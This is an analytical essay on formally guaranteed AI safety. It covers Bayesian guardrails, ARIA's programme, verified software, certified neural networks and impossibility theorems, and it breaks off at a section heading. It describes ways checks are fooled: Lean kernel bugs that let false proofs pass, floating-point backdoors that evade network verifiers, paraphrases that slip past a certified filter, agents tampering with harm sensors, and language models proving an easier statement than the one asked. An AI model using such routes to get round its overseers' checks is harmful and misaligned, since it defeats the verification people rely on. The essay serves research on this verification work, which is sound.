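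The world model is the hardest part, because nobody can reliably predict what an arbitrary sequence will do in a human body. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) compared demanding such a model to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, suggested an easier test in a reply to critics. A virus has to get into human cells to infect anyone, so a computer could compare every protein the virus encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the sequence if any pair might let the virus in. This is an over-approximation, a model that allows for everything that can happen and some things that can't. It would block some useful gene therapies, but that is acceptable if it never misses a dangerous virus. Whether it would miss any depends on how well the computer can model protein interactions.

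Even with a perfect model of those interactions, the specification could be too narrow. A test for whether a virus can enter human cells doesn't cover every toxin, or a virus that destroys crops.

A correct proof might also not apply to the actual machine. The proof covers only the design, and the machine could have a manufacturing defect or altered software.

Omohundro later said that he and Tegmark had meant for a biosafety board, not a machine, to decide which sequences are safe. The board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine can't make anything else. This is much more feasible, because the proof no longer involves biology. It is also more modest than their paper, in which design software would refuse anything not "provably safe for humans." Researchers would have to wait for the board's approval before making a new sequence.

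### Limiting harm when nobody knows the true theory

A world model can also be a set of competing theories, each with a probability. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) proved what such a set can guarantee. Their guardrail uses these theories to estimate the risk of each action an AI agent proposes and blocks those that are too risky.

The guardrail gives each theory a prior probability before seeing any data. As data arrive, it multiplies each theory's probability by the probability that the theory gave to the data, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The new figure is the theory's posterior probability. Suppose three theories remain:

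| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% |
| B | 9% | 5% |
| C | 1% | 80% |

The average risk is 2.15%, but if C is true the real risk is 80%. If the guardrail used the worst theory every time, the agent could never do anything, because with enough theories one will always predict disaster. The theorem shows which unlikely theories the guardrail can leave out.

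The proof works because the true theory's probability is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior. Suppose a coin is fair and the only rival theory is that it lands heads 75% of the time. Each theory starts with probability 1/2, so 1 divided by the true theory's probability is 2. If the coin lands heads, the true theory's probability falls to 0.4 and the reciprocal rises to 2.5. If it lands tails, the probability rises to 2/3 and the reciprocal falls to 1.5. The average of 2.5 and 1.5 is 2, the same as before.

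Bengio and colleagues show that this reciprocal never increases on average, whatever the theories are. A positive quantity with this property has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever growing twentyfold, so there is at least a 95% chance that the true theory's posterior never falls below a twentieth of its prior. In general, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior never falls below δ times the prior.

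The guardrail can now discard theories as follows:

1. It ranks the theories from most to least probable.
2. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it.
3. It takes the highest chance of harm that any remaining theory gives.

If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays in the set and the true risk never exceeds the guardrail's bound. In the example, setting α to 2% removes C and gives a bound of 5%, while setting it to 0.5% keeps C and gives a bound of 80%.

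This version works even when the agent's own actions affect what data it sees. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent samples from a fixed source, where the guardrail can use the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and chance of harm. In the example, that theory is A, which gives a limit of 1%. But the guarantee begins only after enough data have arrived, and the theorem doesn't specify how much is enough. If C is the true theory in the example, the guardrail has not yet seen enough data.

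### Why the true theory needs prior weight

The theorem requires α to be smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. If that prior is one in a million, 95% confidence means keeping every theory with a posterior of at least one in 20 million. If the prior is zero, no value of α works.

In a variation on the coin example, heads means harm and the coin is fair, but the guardrail considers only two theories, that the coin lands heads 75% of the time and that it lands heads 25% of the time. Each toss shifts the odds between them by a factor of three, towards the 75% theory on heads and the 25% theory on tails. Once there have been seven more tails than heads, the odds favour the 25% theory by 2,187 to 1. A guardrail with α set at one in a thousand then discards the other theory and calculates an upper bound of 25% on the risk, when the true risk is 50%.

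A fair coin will certainly produce such a lead at some point. More data doesn't help, because the guardrail will keep switching which of the two false theories it treats as nearly certain. Bengio and colleagues use a general version of this example to show that their assumption is necessary.

A designer can't check the assumption directly, because knowing how much prior probability the true theory has requires knowing which theory is true. The problem is manageable in a game with a fixed list of possibilities. For an agent acting in the open world, the list would have to include a correct theory of whatever generates the agent's data. Bengio and colleagues describe finding a way around this as an open problem.

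The theorem offers some protection against tampering. Suppose one theory counts harm when it occurs and another counts it only when a sensor records it. As long as the sensor works, the data fit both theories equally well. With α small enough, the guardrail probably keeps both, so if the true theory treats interfering with the sensor as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt to do so.

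Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a small game. An agent chooses one of ten actions on each of up to 25 turns. The rewards depend on one of 1,024 hidden patterns, and the game ends in an explosion if a reward is too large. With α near 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent was safe but earned little. With α near 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were common. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that averages the theories.

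Since each pattern has a prior of 1/1,024, the theorem gives 95% confidence only when α is below about one in 20,000. When α is above 1/1,024, the theorem guarantees nothing. It therefore probably doesn't cover the settings that let the agent accomplish much.

Limiting the risk of each action also doesn't limit the total risk very well. Even a guardrail that used the true theory still allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10% risk per action. Taking 25 actions with a 10% risk each gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

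### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats are not realistic in the near term. (Other critics argue that safety is undecidable in general, which is a separate objection.)

Dickson mainly argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, which can only approximate the world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to show that its onboard software was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk in Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80%.

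Omohundro replied that engineers already follow rules about structures and materials to build bridges that stand for centuries. Those rules could be written in a language such as Lean, and an AI designer could prove that its bridge follows them. Anyone could then check the proof without trusting the designer.

This would be useful, but proving that the bridge follows the rules doesn't prove that it will stand. Another participant pointed out that the rules rely on the engineer being well-meaning. Someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could probably design one that follows every rule. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would not withstand powerful adversaries, and concluded that designers need proofs that a design withstands every attack available to a specified class of adversaries.

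The discussion then turned to the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed in 2024 when a ship lost power and hit it. A sceptic asked how anyone could have proved that the ship would keep its power. A model based on fundamental physics would be impossibly complicated, while a circuit diagram leaves out the possibility that the power supply fails. Omohundro answered that proofs can't prevent physical failures but can help limit how likely they are and how much damage they do. That is a reasonable goal, although the limit then depends on measured failure rates as well as the proof.

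Dickson also argued that the necessary data don't exist. In 2022 one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

Ammann answers that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a proof that a machine won't overheat only requires a model that correctly keeps the temperature below some limit. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simpler, safer controller when they differ. For some systems, the verifier then has to show only that the safer controller could still recover over the next few moments.

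This is a good answer for machines with a known safe state, but a weaker one when people are involved. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model could allow for a set of possible human behaviours without giving them probabilities. But if the set includes everything people might do in response to an AI system's advice, the verifier will approve almost no advice, and any behaviour left out of the set isn't covered by the guarantee. Ammann accepts that the approach isn't promising for chatbots and recommends it for areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

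Dickson expected AI to help with proofs much sooner than with models and data, while Ammann expected it to speed up modelling too. The mathematical results of 2026 fit both forecasts, since a problem like VP ≠ VNP needs no measurements of the world.

Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They say that a verifier can account for the model's uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 37% for 1,000 steps. Guarantees over long periods therefore need very accurate models, and somebody has to establish ε by observation.

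They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. But a safety guarantee has to cover every path the system might take, whereas carrying out a plan requires predicting what will happen along just one, and the planner can correct mistakes along the way.

### Does the difficulty only move into the world model?

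Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a testing tool that about a million programmers use. Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one part of AI safety but argues that its advocates claim too much.

One objection is that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Omohundro largely agrees, but a gatekeeper avoids the problem because it checks the proof that comes with each output instead of analysing the network.

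Hatfield-Dodds's central objection is that guaranteed safe AI moves the problem without solving it, because a developer has to argue that the world model matches reality instead of arguing that the AI system is safe. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong and why.

Ammann and the 2024 paper reply that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and other outsiders can examine them. Cryptography offers some support for this view. Because the proof for OCB2 depended on a stated condition, researchers could eventually find exactly where the scheme violated it. But finding the violation took 14 years in a system that fits on a page, and a model of an economy or a human body would contain far more assumptions.

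Ammann's reply did not convince Hatfield-Dodds, who objected that advocates use well-understood, closed systems to argue that the approach is feasible, but use general-purpose AI, which works mostly in natural language, to argue that it is important. This seems to me the most serious objection, because Ammann's own list of suitable uses leaves out so much of what people do with AI. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of uses, and that securing critical infrastructure would be valuable even if everything else proved too hard.

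Hatfield-Dodds also considered it pointless to monitor a system that already has a guarantee, which goes too far. The guarantee holds only if the model is accurate enough, and monitoring can check whether it is, provided that errors show up before they cause a disaster.

Some advocates hope that people will use AI only as a tool that produces proofs and verified programs, not as an agent. Hatfield-Dodds expects such tools to lose to general machine learning at many tasks. A user could also easily turn such a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what action to take next and automatically carrying out the answer. In response, Omohundro proposes securing the infrastructure an agent would have to use, so that it matters less whether somebody builds one.

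Hatfield-Dodds most wanted to see a working demonstration. Others thought it unfair to demand one so soon after the 2024 paper, especially since funded projects were already under way.

### What ARIA has built

Many of those projects belong to a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which began in 2024 under David Dalrymple. The programme has £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The original plan was to build tools for writing world models and checking proofs, train AI systems to use them, and apply the result to physical systems such as energy grids. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade people to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

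In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the training part. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial models were improving faster than expected and would probably gain the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools.

ARIA then dropped a planned funding call for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. It had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service, because it hypothesized that developers might not make the riskiest systems openly available. It now considers that hypothesis false. Ammann succeeded Dalrymple, who became an adviser.

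Ammann's revised plan in *Safeguarded AI*, dated May 2026, concentrates on making society more resilient to attacks. Ammann concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Ammann also assumes that AI can help with proofs without people having to trust it blindly, but acknowledges that how much it helps still depends on how aligned and reliable it is. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

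The results ARIA has highlighted are preliminary. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and identified promising uses for AI. The team is now working with companies to build and test them. ARIA is also giving £22 million to eight projects that will test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use, including code on millions of Android devices and systems for containing AI agents.

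Cybersecurity is a sensible choice, since a program is already a formal object and verified software has a longer track record than verified models of the world. Hatfield-Dodds also supports using AI to write verified software, though not as a substitute for other safety work. ARIA said it made the change because AI was progressing quickly, so the change isn't evidence that models of physical systems are unworkable. But the cancelled call would have been a chance to test Dickson's objection on such systems.

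Bengio and three of his co-authors on the Bayesian theorem paper list an affiliation with LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to develop AI that is safe by design. To build a guardrail from the theorem, Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to estimate the posterior probabilities, because calculating them exactly would take far too long. The theorem doesn't account for the errors these networks will make, and an agent might learn to propose actions whose risk the networks underestimate.

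## Verified software and certified neural networks: guarantees on real systems

Verified software has a good record, and much of the evidence comes from people who tried hard to break it. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested eleven compilers, the programs that translate source code into processor instructions. They used a tool called Csmith to generate random C programs, translated each one with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had translated the program incorrectly.

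Yang and colleagues tested eleven C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, and reported more than 325 bugs in three years. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One of the eleven was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its optimizations don't change what a program does. In the other compilers, Csmith found errors in the middle stage, which rewrites code to make it faster. It found none in that stage of CompCert, despite about six years of processor time spent looking.

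They did find errors in the parts the proof didn't cover. Six were in the front end, which reads the source code. In one case, the translated program compared −1 with a number that could only be 0 or 1 and treated −1 as the larger. Two others came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a 16-bit limit on a number in an instruction. The next program in the chain rejected the faulty instruction. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the front end.

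Csmith mainly targets the middle stage, so its failure to find errors there is strong evidence that the stage is correct. This result is weaker evidence about features that Csmith's programs didn't use, such as floating-point arithmetic.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found a similar pattern. They spent more than eight months examining three research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs:

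- Eleven were in the shim layer, the code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk.
- Three were in the verification tools. Two of these could cause a tool to accept an incorrect program.
- Two were in the specifications. One specification didn't rule out carrying out the same request twice.

The researchers found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered, although they looked specifically for protocol bugs and knew of many in mature unverified systems. Most of the shim bugs came from false assumptions. Verdi's server relied on one network read returning a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part had arrived. Chapar relied on a reliable network but sent its updates by a method that can lose or duplicate them.

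Three prototypes are too few to show how common each kind of bug is. But the faulty connecting parts typically contained only a few hundred lines of code, so testers know where to look. The tests that Fonseca and colleagues built for those parts detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

### When AI writes the program and the proof

AI has greatly reduced the human work needed to prove things about software. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a verified AI translation of all 1,276 statements in a textbook from one proof language to another. It took about two days of human work, compared with an estimated 2.75 years by hand. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports that AI agents wrote specifications for three existing codebases and proved more than 1,200 theorems with almost no human labour. The agents also found real bugs in a drone's autopilot, which is better evidence of usefulness than the number of theorems,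 since a theorem can be about something trivial.

AI is also producing a great deal of code without proofs. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) gives the example of a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic built with AI agents in two weeks for less than $20,000. It can compile Linux, but nobody was verifying it.

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file compression program, and proved in Lean that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. The programmer kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, removed the theorems and documentation and had Claude attack the code without telling it that the code had been verified. After 105 million test runs, Claude had found no memory errors in the verified code, but had found two bugs elsewhere.

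The first bug was in lean-zip's ZIP archive reader, which no theorem covered. A 156-byte file can falsely list the size of its contents as several exabytes, and lean-zip crashes when it tries to reserve that much memory.

The second was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that lean-zip and other Lean programs use when they run. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. The sum has to fit in 64 bits, so if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, it wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes but let the program write far more.

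Neither bug contradicts the theorem about compressing and decompressing, which covers only files that lean-zip compressed itself. An attacker would send a file made some other way. A program that copied its input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, although lean-zip has other theorems about the compression format.

Developers can choose which unverified code to rely on. Amazon uses a program verified in Lean to generate the random noise that protects people's privacy in a data-sharing service. According to a June presentation from the Lean project (2026), the deployed code doesn't go through Lean's compiler, so users have to trust a custom translation tool instead.

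They also have to trust the proof checker. Lean checks proofs with a small core program, the kernel, and in July 2026 people found two bugs that let a malicious program get any statement accepted, even a false one. The Lean (2026) release notes credit the first discovery to Patrick Hulin, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. That first bug did not affect the procedure Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from people who might be dishonest.

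The second bug did affect that procedure. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, and the disproof depended on the bug. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers as saying that they pushed a fix an hour after receiving the report. A separate checker called nanoda didn't have the same bug, but according to Lean's notes, Kumar could fool both Lean and nanoda by also exploiting a different bug in nanoda. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a nonsensical proof that Lean accepted because of a bug in a function for cutting up text, outside the kernel.

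These bugs matter most when a proof's author wants to get an invalid proof accepted. Tegmark and Omohundro propose running an untrusted AI system's program once its proof passes a check, so their proposal has to allow for such an author. Using several independent checkers would help, since the author would then need to exploit a bug in each.

An AI system can also prove the wrong statement. Jones warns in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* (2026) that language models sometimes prove an easier statement instead of the original. Someone therefore has to compare the proved statement with the original, as Szeider did for the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

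### Certifying a distance around an image

Nobody can write a complete specification for recognizing a cat, so proofs about image classifiers usually cover a narrower property. An attacker can often change the label a network gives an image by altering the image too slightly for people to notice, so researchers try to prove that no alteration below a certain size can change the label.

In 2019 the only method that could do this for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, was randomized smoothing. It works as follows:

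1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to each. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Classify every copy with an ordinary network.
3. Give the image the most common label.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible guarantee for this method. If the winning label comes up with probability p, where p is more than 1/2, no change smaller than

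R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the majority's answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a fraction p of the area to its left. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the image's values, which run from 0 to 1.

The proof works because changing the image only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. Cohen and colleagues showed that the worst case is a network whose boundary between labels is flat and perpendicular to the shift. For that network, a change of size d lowers the winning label's probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which reaches 1/2 when d = R. The theorem assumes nothing else about the network, so it applies to networks of any size.

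For example, if σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. After a change of size 0.5, the winning label would still have a probability of at least 91%.

This guarantee is small in practice. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A change of size 1.16 spread evenly over them alters each by about 0.003, or three quarters of one brightness step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Brightening the whole image by 1% of the full range is a change of size 3.9, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

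Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet image and left up to a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. Their smoothed classifier with σ = 0.5 labelled 57% of images correctly, and they could certify the correct label against any change smaller than 1 for 37% of all images.

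### Certificates in 2026

Many newer versions of smoothing use a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images, to clean up each noisy copy before classifying it. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) credits this method with the best results. This approach works less well for larger radii. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains that the diffusion model can then misjudge the noise, which leaves the classifier with images unlike those it trained on.

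Some methods replace the sampling with a calculation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 81% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10's small images. The best earlier method in its comparison reached 29% at the same radius, which limits the sum of the absolute changes to an image. But the new method calculates the effect of the noise using a locally linear approximation of the network, which Cohen and colleagues' theorem doesn't need.

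Other researchers limit how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. The limit for a whole network is at most the product of the limits for its layers, but this product quickly becomes too large to be useful. If each of 32 layers can stretch distances by a factor of 1.5, the product is more than 400,000. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses layers that never increase distances. With two billion parameters, it labelled 41.0% of ImageNet images correctly and certified 22.4% at radius 1, compared with 14.2% for an earlier network of this type. The 22.4% is still below the 37% from 2019, though these certificates are exact and need no sampling.

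Other tools take a finished network and a stated property, and either prove the property or find a counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 of them. The tested networks ranged from aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each to an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of the test problems for that classifier allowed changes to only one pixel. The vision transformers, image networks of the same general type as language models, had only two or three layers.

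Even networks trained to be easy to certify lose a lot of accuracy. One such network labelled 83.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but the winning tool could certify only 66.0% when every pixel value could change by up to two brightness steps. For changes of up to eight steps, the best certified figure was 35.5%. The tool left about 5% of 60,000 problems undecided, despite having 1,000 seconds for each.

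Verifiers can also be wrong. In the main part of the competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a required counterexample. The winner made one such error in more than 3,000 problems, the fourth-placed tool made 94, and an early prototype made 955. The organizers usually don't know the right answer, so a false claim that a property holds may go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. The organizers want the tools to eventually supply proofs that others can check.

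One set of problems comes fairly close to a safety filter for a chatbot. A network with 128 hidden units has to recognize, for example, when someone asks whether they are talking to a robot. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the network classifies. The researchers generated paraphrases of a sentence, found the smallest box containing their lists of numbers, and asked for a proof that the network classifies everything in the box correctly. The proof doesn't cover a new paraphrase whose numbers fall outside the box, and someone trying to get past a filter would look for such a paraphrase.

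### Rounding errors and hidden backdoors

Most verifiers prove properties of a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so calculating 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1.

Jia and Rinard (*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, 2020) used floating-point rounding errors to find inputs that showed two verifiers to be unsound, meaning that they can certify something false. Many verifiers now account for rounding in their own calculations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (*No Soundness in the Real World*, 2025) showed that their certificates can still be false for the deployed network, because it may round differently.

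They added a neuron to a network that reads handwritten digits. The neuron computes a sum like the one above, and its result depends on the precision of the hardware or the order in which the hardware adds numbers. In the environment the attacker has chosen, the network gives wrong answers, and its accuracy falls from 98.11% to 0.11%. One version failed when a graphics processor classified images one at a time but worked normally when the same processor and software classified ten at once, so testing it in batches of ten would not have exposed the problem.

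Szász and colleagues tried ten verifier configurations. All ten detected the easiest of the backdoors that depended on the order of addition, but missed the hardest of these, which never activated in the eight environments tested, and the one that depended on precision. An attacker would have to supply the network and know something about the machine that will run it. The defence is to fix the hardware, the precision and the order of operations, and then verify that exact computation. This is much easier for a controller in an aircraft than for a model running on a changing mix of processors.

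Rounding also complicates the competition between verifiers. The earlier rules accepted counterexamples that were slightly off, so two tools could give contradictory answers and both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample has had to satisfy the input conditions exactly.

### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what algorithm a trained network has learned. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used this understanding to shorten proofs about a network. They studied very small transformers that find the largest of several numbers, and proved lower bounds on their accuracy.

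The simplest proof runs the network on every possible input. This gives the exact accuracy, but the proof becomes impossibly long as inputs get longer. If the inputs are lists of numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 17 million possible lists of four numbers and about 10³⁶ lists of twenty. If somebody has found that the network attends mostly to the largest number and copies it, a proof can instead check a few facts about the network's weights that make this happen. This proof is much shorter, but it has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out, so it guarantees a lower accuracy.

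Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that more understanding gives shorter proofs. They also found that a more faithful explanation gives a better bound, so the bound can be used to test the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for this purpose and cites two later papers that use it. The networks in the 2024 study had one layer and lacked components found in ordinary language models. Gross and colleagues left larger models to future work.

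The main obstacle they identified is that small unexplained errors accumulate. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 effects, each of which can move the network's score by up to 0.1 in either direction. A proof has to allow for all of them pushing the same way, a total of 10, so it fails if the right answer leads by only 3. But if the effects were independent and equally likely to go either way, they would add up to more than 3 against the right answer only about once in a thousand cases.

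Gross and colleagues suggest that guarantees about typical cases might get around this. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, works on a version of the idea called heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by treating its parts as independent until someone points out a connection between them. In the example, a heuristic argument would estimate a failure rate of about 0.1%, where the proof guarantees nothing. New information can overturn such an estimate, but not a correct proof.

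A safety guarantee is difficult to give because the parts may be connected in a way nobody has noticed. If someone has planted a backdoor, the 100 small effects could all push in the same direction whenever a particular trigger appears. A heuristic argument that accounted for the trigger would give the right estimate, but someone would have to find the trigger first.

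## Theorems that say safety cannot be guaranteed

The best neural network verifier of 2026 left about 5% of one large set of problems undecided. Better tools can reduce that share for networks of a fixed size. But for computer programs in general, no tool can settle every question about behaviour, however much time and computing power it has. Henry Gordon Rice proved this in his 1951 dissertation, and several recent papers apply his theorem, or closely related results, to AI.

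### Rice's theorem

By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, and a procedure can decide some of these, such as whether the program is shorter than 100 lines.

The proof starts from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure answers it correctly for every program. If such a procedure existed, we could write a program that applies the procedure to the program's own code and then does the opposite of the answer. The program would run forever if the answer was "stops" and stop if the answer was "runs forever", so the procedure would be wrong either way.

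Now suppose a company has a checker that always correctly decides whether a program will ever delete the company's backups. To find out whether some program Q stops, we write a new program that does the following:

1. It runs Q in a sealed-off simulation, where Q can't touch the backups.
2. If Q stops, it deletes the backups.

The new program deletes the backups exactly when Q stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Since no program can do that, the checker can't exist. The same argument works for other kinds of behaviour.

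Programs that defeat a checker can look ordinary. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and nobody had proved the conjecture when the paper appeared in November. A test run covering every even number up to about two million found nothing wrong.

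Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. CompCert's developers succeeded because they needed a proof for only one compiler, not a method for verifying every compiler.

### Programs that ask the checker about themselves

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, proved that an AI system can't be safe, trusted and generally intelligent all at once. Their definitions are strict:

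- A safe system never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
- A trusted system is one that people assume is safe.
- A generally intelligent system has some chance of solving every problem that a human can provably solve.

The theorem covers any AI system that answers certain kinds of question, such as whether a program always stops. The proof uses a program that queries the system on whether that same program always stops. The program runs forever if the system answers yes, and stops otherwise. A safe system can't answer yes, because the answer would then be false. So the program stops, and anyone who assumes the system is safe can prove it. The answer "no" would also be false, so the system has to answer "don't know" to a problem that a human can solve.

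This result depends mostly on the definition of general intelligence. We could write the same program about a person, so that it runs forever if Alice says it will stop. If Alice is never wrong, she can't say that it will stop, although her colleague can prove that it does. By this definition, Alice isn't generally intelligent either. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that people reason better than AI systems overall, and they accept that looser definitions may be good enough in practice.

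Pérez-Acle studied a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which ones may run. The programs can use unlimited time and memory. The paper considers three possible rules, one at a time:

- The program never performs a forbidden action.
- Its published output never depends on a secret.
- It eventually answers every request.

The gatekeeper has one rulebook for approving programs and another for refusing them, and each verdict needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle proved that the two rulebooks can't both be correct and complete for any of the three rules. With the first rule, the gatekeeper can eventually catch every violation by running the program, but it can't clear every safe program, because one that has behaved well so far may misbehave at the next step. With the other two rules, it can neither clear every good program nor catch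 every bad one.

A time limit makes all three rules decidable. If programs may run for only T steps, the gatekeeper can run each one to the end and check what it does. But a gatekeeper that is always right can't be much faster than this on every program, because a program can run the gatekeeper on itself and use the remaining time to make the verdict wrong.

Random programs rarely cause this problem. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million of them, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among unsafe programs with 24 instructions, the longest in the sample, an eight-step test missed 30.2%, a 32-step test missed 0.2% and a 128-step test missed none. The paper calls the obstruction "adversarial rather than typical". Random programs may differ greatly from the ones AI systems write, so these percentages may not apply to real agents.

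### Conclusions that outrun the proof

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) defines safety as any non-trivial property of what a program computes. It considers systems that can carry out any computation and rewrite themselves without restriction, and concludes that no verifier for all such systems can be always right, complete and fast. It also uses Rice's theorem to prove that, for certain ways of rewriting, no algorithm can decide for every system whether it will still be safe after its next rewrite.

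Gumbau Mezquita's further conclusion, that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can be certified safe permanently, doesn't follow. Suppose version k of a program outputs 1/k whatever the input. The program never stops changing, but a one-line proof shows that every version outputs a number between 0 and 1. No algorithm works for all self-modifying systems, but a designer may only need a proof for one.

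The gap is wider in a paper that gained more public attention. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) calls an AI system aligned if it processes acceptable prompts and blocks unacceptable ones, and secure if attackers can't make it do otherwise. The paper concludes that some harmful prompts will get past any set of guardrails, whatever the system's architecture. In June 2026, NIST, where Vassilev works, told the public that for every AI system there is some prompt that would make it break its rules.

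The proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. For any proof checker, there are true statements of the form "every program that outputs the text x is longer than n bits" that it can't verify. Vassilev takes x to be a forbidden prompt. But the unprovable statement is then about how far the prompt can be compressed, not whether it is harmful, and a guardrail doesn't need to compute the former to block the prompt. By the paper's definitions, the policy already blocks x. A chatbot that accepts only ten vetted questions would let no harmful prompt through, although it couldn't prove Chaitin's statements either.

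The conclusion may still be true of useful chatbots, since attackers have found ways around their guardrails for years. NIST recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating the guardrails and limiting the damage when an attack succeeds. This is good advice, but the evidence for it is the record of successful attacks, not the theorem.

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) defines perfect safety as zero harm on every possible input and argues that perfectly safe systems have measure zero, meaning they make up a vanishing share of all possible systems. Yao treats this as a reason to think nobody can find one. But the whole numbers also have measure zero among the real numbers, and anyone can name one. Developers don't pick AI systems at random, so the share of safe ones doesn't determine how hard they are to build.

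### Ways around the theorems, and what they cost

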